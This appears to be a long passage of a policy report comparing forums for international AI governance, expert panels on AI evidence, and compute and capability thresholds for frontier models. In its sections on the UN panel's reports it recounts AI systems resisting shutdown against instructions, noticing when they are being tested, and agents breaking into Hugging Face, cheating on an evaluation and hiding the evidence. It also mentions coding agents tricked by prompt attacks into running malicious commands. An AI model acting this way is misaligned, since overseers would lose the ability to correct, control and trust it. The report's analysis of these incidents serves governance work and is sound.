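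The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its Hiroshima process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The group includes the United States but not China or any country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The G20 may be more promising. Its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, and Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). However, the G20 works by consensus, so a single member can weaken a text, and its declarations are not law.

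The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. The convention takes effect only after five states ratify it, including three Council members, and it applies only to states that ratify. Its status therefore depends on the number of ratifications rather than the longer list of signatures.

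Its scope is a bigger limitation. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, but a lawyer would have to argue that a runaway agent in a company's test posed that risk.

#### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

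Norway and Finland launched a more direct initiative on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is barely a page long and makes three requests:

1. Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
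3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Finnish president's office listed 22 names that day. One was the president of the European Commission, and the others were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The countries included Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, an unusually wide range for a text drafted so quickly. The United States, China, India, Britain, France and Japan were not on the list, though the Call remains open to other leaders.

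The third request goes further than anything else here, but states would only have to "explore" the institution. A government that endorsed the Call could meet this commitment by holding one seminar on the subject.

#### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, which has three main commitments:

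1. **Evaluation:** The signatories will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
2. **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They will also build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
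3. **Warning:** The signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will provide safe channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown commitment is the most useful part because it applies during training and internal use, which most product-safety rules don't cover. It also applies to the two companies that have reported the most serious incidents of this kind.

The declaration's wording is weaker elsewhere. Governments "recognize the need" to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, but don't promise to settle it. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines and assigns no one to check whether the signatories keep their promises.

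Only five of the Call's 20 countries signed in Paris. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the 15 that did not. The United States and China did not sign either. The list of companies does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

### Forums led by China and the United States

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It presented the plan as a way to help developing countries share in AI, which is a real attraction for governments outside the G7. The United States is very unlikely to join a body that its main competitor founded and hosts. A government considering joining should check whether the charter lets the organisation test models or require incident reports. Without such powers, the organisation may still do a lot of good by sharing technology, but it would not be overseeing civilisational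 risk.

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a fact sheet that the White House published after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the fact sheet, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with a meeting due by November. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

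Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, a pair of teleprinter lines that the American and Soviet governments agreed on in a memorandum in June 1963. An annex specified the equipment at each end and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. An AI channel is harder to set up in one respect, because "AI incident" has no agreed meaning, whereas both sides in 1963 knew what a nuclear missile was.

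Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were still establishing the channel, more than six weeks after the announcement.

Later that month, Trump and Xi met again in China, around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Such an agreement could matter a great deal, but outsiders cannot check it, and even the participants may remember it differently. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but the two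 governments may disagree about whether that is enough.

Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower point in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a treaty either, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can quote the other's account.

### The forums compared

| Forum | United States and China | Legal force | Speed | Acceptance by other states |
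|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Open to both | None | About one meeting a year | High, though poorer states need help to attend |
| General Assembly | Both, one vote each | Recommendations | Months | High if the vote is not divided |
| Security Council | Both, with vetoes | Can bind every UN member | Hours to meet, but a veto can stop any decision | Mixed, since most states have no seat |
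| AI summits | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | None | About one a year | Wide |
| G20 | Both | None | One summit a year | Fair |
| G7 | United States only | None | One summit a year | Low |
| Council of Europe convention | United States has signed, China has not | Binds states that ratify | Years | Mainly European |
| Call for Control | Neither on the first list | None | Weeks | Good for its size |
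| Paris Declaration | Neither, but several American companies | None | Weeks | Untested |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China leads, United States unlikely | Depends on its charter | Untested | Probably good among developing countries |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Both, and nobody else | Political promise | Fast when both leaders want it | Low, since others have no say |

No forum in the table does well on all four tests. The Security Council comes closest on paper, but a single veto cancels its advantages.

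### How the choice goes wrong

The United States and China had 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025. A coalition that includes neither government therefore has direct legal power over at most a tenth of it. The Paris Declaration partly makes up for this by including American companies, but a company would break its promise if its own government ordered it to. For example, if the signatories asked OpenAI to publish a test result and the White House classified it, OpenAI would withhold the result.

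The number of signatories does not measure how much risk an agreement covers, but a coalition can still be worth having. Its members can agree on test methods now, and a later agreement with the United States or China could adopt them.

**Duplicate bodies.** Most of the UN's forums on AI governance appeared within two years, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. Russia insisted that its November draft would not create duplicate processes, but the European Union worried that it might interfere with another process. Mexico, which voted for the draft, asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given.

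Overlapping forums are hardest on small countries. A foreign ministry with two officials who understand AI cannot send them to Geneva, New York, Shanghai and Paris and also keep someone at home to write the law. Zambia abstained in November because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. If these countries can't afford to attend, the governments speaking at a forum open to everyone will mostly be the same ones as at the G7.

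Several forums can also leave the same gap. Russia's draft excludes military AI, and the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence. 72news.ru reported that UN talks on regulating AI weapons had been put off until 2028. The two leading military powers' most recent understanding on the subject is the oral one from November. Each exclusion may have made its text easier to agree on, but together they leave hardly any written rules for the uses of AI that could start a war.

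**Broad texts without duties.** Officials often have to produce a declaration by the last day of a summit, and the easiest way is to remove whatever somebody dislikes. Usually, the remaining text says little more than that AI should be safe and benefit everyone. A draft contains a duty if it specifies who must do what by when, and if others could tell whether they had done it. An example is "Each signatory will report serious incidents to the others within 72 hours." The Paris Declaration's line "We recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" isn't a duty, because it doesn't require anyone to act.

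Vague texts can be useful for bringing governments into a process before anyone is ready to make promises, and the Paris Declaration built on both the Seoul commitments and the Call. But officials should expect a second text that sets out duties, and should set a date for it before the first meeting ends.

### Using more than one forum

Governments can use more than one forum. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, after years of failure in larger meetings. The three governments then opened the treaty to all states, and more than a hundred others joined. France and China, which were still developing their own weapons, stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years.

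The same order could work for AI incidents. The United States and China would first write down what counts as an incident and how soon each must warn the other. They could then offer the text to other states through the G20 or the General Assembly. Countries that signed in Paris could meanwhile develop the common tests, since they don't need Chinese or American permission to do so. This plan addresses the American objections fairly well because it creates no central authority. Its weakness is that the incident agreement depends on two governments that may fall out over trade or Taiwan.

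Other states may also refuse a text that two powers wrote for themselves. China and India stayed out of the 1987 agreement on the ozone layer until richer members agreed in 1990 to fund poorer members' replacement of the banned chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For AI, the equivalent might be money to attend the meetings, access to test results and a share of the computing power needed to repeat the tests. The Call asks governments to give every region access to trusted evaluation, but neither it nor the Paris Declaration names a funder.

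## Agreeing on the evidence

Governments will bargain badly in any forum if they disagree about what AI systems can do. Suppose a draft treaty restricts agents that can break into power grids without human help. A government that believes such agents exist will see the restriction as a minimum precaution, while one that doubts they exist will see it as a rival's attempt to slow it down, and both may be sincere.

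In 1958, before talks on a nuclear test ban, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how well anyone could detect a secret explosion. They agreed on a network of about 170 land stations, which gave the diplomats something definite to negotiate over. Then American scientists analysed new data and concluded that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet officials suspected a pretext, and the treaty of 1963 left underground tests out, partly because the two sides never settled how to check for them. The experts had not agreed on how to revise their findings, and such an agreement matters even more for AI, which changes every few months.

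### The UN's scientific panel

The main attempt to build a shared account of the evidence on AI is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed those 40 for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

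The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Iran and Israel each have a member, as do India and Pakistan. American officials can't easily claim that Americans had no part in the panel's work, though they can still dispute its authority.

The Assembly also restricted what the panel may do. It covers only non-military uses of AI, so even chemical and biological misuse is outside its remit when armed forces are involved. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its job is to synthesise existing research, so it doesn't run its own tests and can't make a company hand over data.

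### The preliminary report

The United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It reported that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reported that leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. The panel concluded that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

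The UN panel's preliminary report uses the word "may" without giving a probability. Its members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in full, so a reader can't tell how many of the 40 experts support a particular sentence. Small differences in wording also get lost in news coverage. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), reported this as a warning that nothing guarantees the technology won't cause catastrophic harm. Both statements may be true, but the first doesn't imply the second, because an agent can ignore an instruction, such as one to use British spelling, without causing catastrophic harm.

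The panel reported that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, are poorly understood. It also counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence on how well they work, so nobody can yet show that any particular rule has made frontier AI safer.

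The panel comes closest to giving advice in a short passage headed "Acting under uncertainty". It observed that governments always act under uncertainty, but that with AI the capabilities outpace regulation, a few actors build the frontier systems, and some mistakes can't be reversed. It added that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. The panel went no further, as its mandate requires. António Guterres drew the practical conclusion and told governments not to wait, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, gave their own views on the competitive race in a separate message, which Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes. This separation is good because a government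 can reject Guterres's advice and still accept the panel's findings.

### The September brief

The panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first came out on 21 September 2026 and examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The brief mainly argues that greater ability may not make an agent safer. Ordinary AI errors come from missing knowledge or misread requests, so a more capable system should make fewer of them. But an agent with a misaligned goal will pursue it more effectively if its planning improves. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as calling the incident a documented example of this second pattern, because the agents pursued a goal that no developer had assigned, cheating on an evaluation and hiding the evidence.

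According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page on which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduces its brief, the brief doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it makes no recommendations. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the panel doesn't take this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The panel is less cautious when it warns that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". One incident in which, as the panel itself found, people had overlooked basic cybersecurity is weak evidence for a conclusion about safeguards in general.

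Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied sharply to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the harmful shortcuts were the logical result of a company giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing its rules weakly, and that nothing mysterious happened inside the model. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives, as when the panel wrote that some agents "willingly" risked their own reward for the benefit of the group. The panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think it didn't keep to that rule.

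They are right about the drafting. They are less convincing when they say that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, since a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets. Both sides accept that the agents got into systems they should not have entered, and disagree mainly over whether to blame the training or the management. A brief for rival governments could list the observations separately from the explanations, so that a government could accept the observations while still disputing the explanations.

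### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February, five months before the panel's first report. The series grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of this edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. Its secretariat is in the British government's AI Security Institute. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, and the outside reviewers included people from AI companies, but the writers decided the final content. The United States backed the first edition but not this one.

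The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that general-purpose AI had kept improving, above all in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, though it still failed at some tasks that look easy. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible.

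They also recorded where experts disagree. Some consider catastrophic loss of control plausible and others dismiss it. Economists differ over how many jobs AI will affect, and it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. These passages may be the most useful in the document for a negotiator, because they show which claims an opponent can reasonably contest.

The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because Bengio has a leading role in both and the UN panel repeatedly cites the February report. It does so, for example, when discussing the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either decide before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late.

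The two documents also define loss of control differently. In the February report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel's brief says it occurs when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An escape that engineers end after three days might count under the panel's definition but not under the report's. Two ministers citing respected scientists could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has happened, even if they agree on the facts.

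### What the climate panel does differently

The obvious model for both is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment bodies founded in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and any of the 195 member governments can hold up a sentence. The scientists also use set terms to grade how likely their findings are. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

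| | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Chair and writing team, with advisers nominated by governments | Elected scientists, mostly from government nominations |
| Who controls the text | The 40 members | Chair and writers | Scientists for the chapters, governments for the summary |
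| How it states confidence | In words, with a list of evidence gaps | In words, with disagreements recorded | Defined scales |
| Time between full reports | One year | About one year | Five to seven years or more |

Line-by-line approval allows governments to remove material from a summary. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures from one summary that sorted greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income, although the material stayed in the full report. The benefit is that a government that has approved a sentence will find it embarrassing to call the sentence false. But approval does not guarantee later support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

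For now, independence from governments is therefore worth more to an AI panel than their approval. In 2026, the United States would probably have blocked any summary that needed its consent, or removed its substance. The UN panel could still adopt the IPCC's graded language in its next report, because that needs no government's permission.

### How fast the evidence goes out of date

The panel's figures show why an annual report is too slow. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months. The table uses the shortest and longest values of *d* in the panel's range.

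| Time between updates | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if it takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

So if agents could do one-day tasks when one report came out, they could do tasks of three to eight days by the next. The panel's chart of results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, shows a recent doubling time of 4.6 months, at which rate task length would grow about sixfold in a year. The trend is unlikely to last six years, but the bottom row shows why the IPCC's timetable would be too slow to be useful here.

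The arithmetic describes only software tasks, which are easier to score than most work, and an agent that can finish tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. Reports are also out of date when they appear, because their experiments used older models. The panel handled this sensibly. It cited a test in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour ones, and it called such results a lower bound on what newer systems can do.

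Short briefs are the quickest remedy. The panel published its first about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Two "key updates" to the *International AI Safety Report* had served a similar purpose in late 2025. The panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is the transcript of one such session in June.

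Briefs produced quickly have less agreement behind them, because fewer people have time to check them and object. The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version", and a hostile reviewer would likely have caught some of what Tucker and colleagues complained about. A brief that turns out to be wrong could also discredit the annual report, just as the new American data soured the talks after 1958.

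National statistics offices handle inflation in a way that would suit AI. They argue for years about how to measure it, then publish a new figure every month that hardly anyone disputes. Governments could likewise agree once on definitions, a set of tests and a scale of confidence, then let experts add results each quarter without asking permission. Interpretation could wait for the annual report. The tests are the weak point because AI keeps becoming too capable for them, so the agreement would need a procedure for replacing them.

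### Deciding before the evidence is in

Even quarterly figures won't settle how likely a severe loss of control is. The usual answer is the precautionary principle. The version most governments have accepted, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage, and lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. The declaration is about the environment, but the argument carries over to AI fairly directly:

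1. A severe loss of control could do harm that nobody could undo.
2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is.
3. The surest way to get one would be to let such failures happen and count them.
4. Governments should therefore not wait for an estimate before taking measures whose cost is reasonable.

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong form of it, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, forbids everything, including precautions. Slowing AI down, for example, might delay a cancer drug or leave a country open to attack by a less careful rival. People can also use the principle to demand whatever restriction they already wanted, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe.

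This objection defeats the strong form of the precautionary principle but not the Rio version, which covers only cost-effective measures and doesn't require precaution to win every time. In 2000 the European Commission added conditions that make the principle harder to abuse. There should be some evidence of danger at the start, and any measure should be proportionate, take account of the costs of acting and of not acting, and be reviewed as evidence arrives. The September brief provides that initial evidence for the danger of agents escaping from tests, but not for the further claim that escaped agents could defeat every government at once. It therefore supports keeping agents under test away from the open internet much better than it supports a ban on training them.

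Governments can also act without agreeing on exactly how likely a disaster is. Suppose a measure costing $10 billion a year would halve the yearly chance of the $50 trillion disaster in the earlier liability example. The measure pays for itself if that chance is above 0.04% (one in 2,500), because half of 0.04% of $50 trillion is $10 billion. An expert who says 0.1% and one who says 5% can both support it, since both put the chance above 0.04%. Some will still say it is lower, and Narayanan and Kapoor would add that any such number is a guess when the risk is speculative. But it is easier to argue about whether the chance exceeds 0.04% than about whether AI is an existential threat.

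### How the evidence can fail

The UN panel admits that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel's account of AI's hacking abilities relies heavily on publications by Anthropic, which built the model in question, and on work by Anthropic's partners. The September brief had better evidence because it could also use an investigation by METR, but there might have been no brief if OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet. Companies can distort the evidence by hiding a failure or advertising a frightening ability, and a panel that only reads existing research has little defence against either.

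Committees also tend to write statements that nobody could oppose. The preliminary report says that getting the benefits of AI while limiting the risks "requires good governance", which gives readers nothing to act on. More usefully, it also reports that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A ministry can act on that finding immediately by keeping those agents away from its payroll. A reviewer can test a draft by asking what someone would do differently after reading each finding. If most of the answers are "nothing", the experts probably reached consensus by leaving out what they disagreed about, and a minority statement would have been more informative.

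The most common failure of expert panels may be that nobody uses their reports. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which can discuss its findings but makes no decisions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone handles this better. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their limits at least every four years using current scientific information, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. The experts therefore know which decision their report will inform, and governments can't easily carry out the reassessment without reading it.

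There is no AI treaty to which such a clause could be added, but governments could start with a smaller commitment. British ministers are expected to answer a parliamentary committee's report within two months and say which recommendations they accept. States that support the UN panel could promise the same for each of its findings, saying whether they accept it, what evidence they have if they reject it, and what they will change. Rejections would be as useful as acceptances because they would show negotiators which facts states still dispute.

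## Setting thresholds and testing models

The Montreal Protocol limits quantities of named gases, which any competent chemist can measure. AI has no equivalent unit, so governments that agree a model could be dangerous still have to choose what to measure. In practice, they choose between the computation used to train the model and its capabilities.

### Compute thresholds

The EU started with a threshold for computation. Under the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A leading AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. A hundred would take almost eight years, so most universities and start-ups fall below the threshold.

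The main advantage of a training compute threshold is that developers can work out the total before the model exists, because they reserve chips long before a large training run. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the EU AI Act's preamble, gives this reason for requiring early notice. A developer must tell the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

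The main disadvantage is that training a model to the same ability takes less computation every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of a little under threefold a year. The table shows how much computation would be needed for an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP if the requirement fell threefold or sixfold a year.

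| Years later | Falls 3 times a year | Falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

The computing power needed to train a model with this ability falls below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. By the fourth year at the faster rate, a hundred of those 2023 chips could train such a model in about three weeks.

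Meanwhile, developers keep spending more on training, so unremarkable models now exceed the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. A fixed threshold therefore covers some models it should exclude and misses others it should cover.

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise it. A regulator who worries about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, should lower it, because the pathogen is no less deadly when better models exist. But a threshold that kept falling would soon cover more developers than anyone could supervise. For civilisational risks, a compute threshold mostly gives governments a year or two of warning before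 a dangerous ability becomes cheap to develop, and they have to use that time to build other defences.

EU law allows for some correction. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing what the model can and can't do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms improve and adding tests of capability.

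Progress has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. The Act's consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold ties the duty to the danger itself, so it doesn't drift when training gets cheaper. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, is a useful example because the company has since reached its top level. For hacking, the framework has two levels:

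- **High:** The model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Critical:** The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

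OpenAI uses test results to make decisions in stages. Before running automated tests, it sets the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. If the model gets such a score, specialists can examine it more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

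In February 2026, OpenAI treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking, as a precaution. According to Reuters, OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed the model as Critical. Two days later, it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

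The "Critical" level therefore changed who could use which abilities, but it was not a ban. Whether that was enough depends on how well the model's refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure. An agreement that copies such levels needs a separate test of the safeguards.

The definitions also leave a lot to judgement, since two competent testers could disagree about what counts as "well-defended". The levels may not last either. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, and no government has to approve the new ones.

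### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU AI Act uses both kinds of threshold. The amount of computation used to train a model usually determines whether its developer has extra duties, and those developers must then find out what their models can do. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

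The Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. They can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, but the legal duties still apply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure with these main steps:

1. The company writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers. It states which risks it will accept and what protection each tier needs.
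2. During development, it runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as after a certain amount of computation.
3. Before release, it fully assesses the Code's four listed risks and any others it has found.
4. If a risk is too high, it adds protection and assesses the model again.
5. It decides whether to go ahead, and sends the AI Office a report before the model goes on sale.

The company also has to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. Such forecasts would help any government preparing for a dangerous ability, but only the AI Office is guaranteed the unredacted framework.

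According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception makes some sense, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means that a developer outside Europe can release European companies from the commitment by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

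### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks were to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

Publication is easy to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies, so eight of the 20 had not published one, which was the simplest of their commitments.

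It is much harder to say whether anyone has broken the promise to hold back, because each company chose its own thresholds. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, such a clause makes the most careful company's standards depend partly on the least careful company's behaviour, much as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

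Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians publicly accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and the commitments did not give anyone the job of judging compliance.

### Red lines

Red lines are prohibitions, unlike thresholds, which trigger duties. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The organisers gave examples, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission, but left the choice to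 governments.

With a few weeks left, governments had no such agreement. The closest was the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, which covers only one use of AI and has no enforcement mechanism.

Red lines work better for uses than for abilities. A general can obey an order not to connect a model to a missile system, but a developer may learn only after training that its model can copy itself across the internet, and by then the model has already crossed the line. A red line on an ability therefore needs a warning level below it. At the faster rate in the UN panel's range, task length grows 2.8 times in six months, so a developer that tests twice a year should set the warning level at about a third of the limit.

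### Chinese frameworks

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with red lines that mark intolerable risks and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. The table compares the dangers the framework covers with those in two Western documents.

| Danger | EU Code of Practice | Shanghai framework | OpenAI framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
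| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, including deception and self-copying | Partly, through limits on self-improvement |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No, OpenAI handles it under other policies |

On this comparison, the Shanghai framework is closer to the EU's Code than OpenAI's is. Shanghai's and OpenAI's early results were similar. In July 2025 the Shanghai researchers reported that none of the models they tested had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most were past the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. That month OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, also because it could not rule out the danger.

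*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece reprinted by the Swiss security policy centre GCSP, finds wider agreement. It reports that South Korea's rules, a Chinese standards committee's framework and a draft American bill all use a compute marker near 10²⁶ FLOP, and it proposes a shared band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The piece promotes a campaign for a global compact and summarises these texts at second hand, so a drafter should check the originals. A shared band would also drift, as the EU's threshold does.

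There is agreement on paper, but the Shanghai framework is voluntary and doesn't bind other Chinese developers. Many of those developers publish their models' weights, so they could not reserve a model's full hacking abilities for a few testers, as OpenAI did with Astra.

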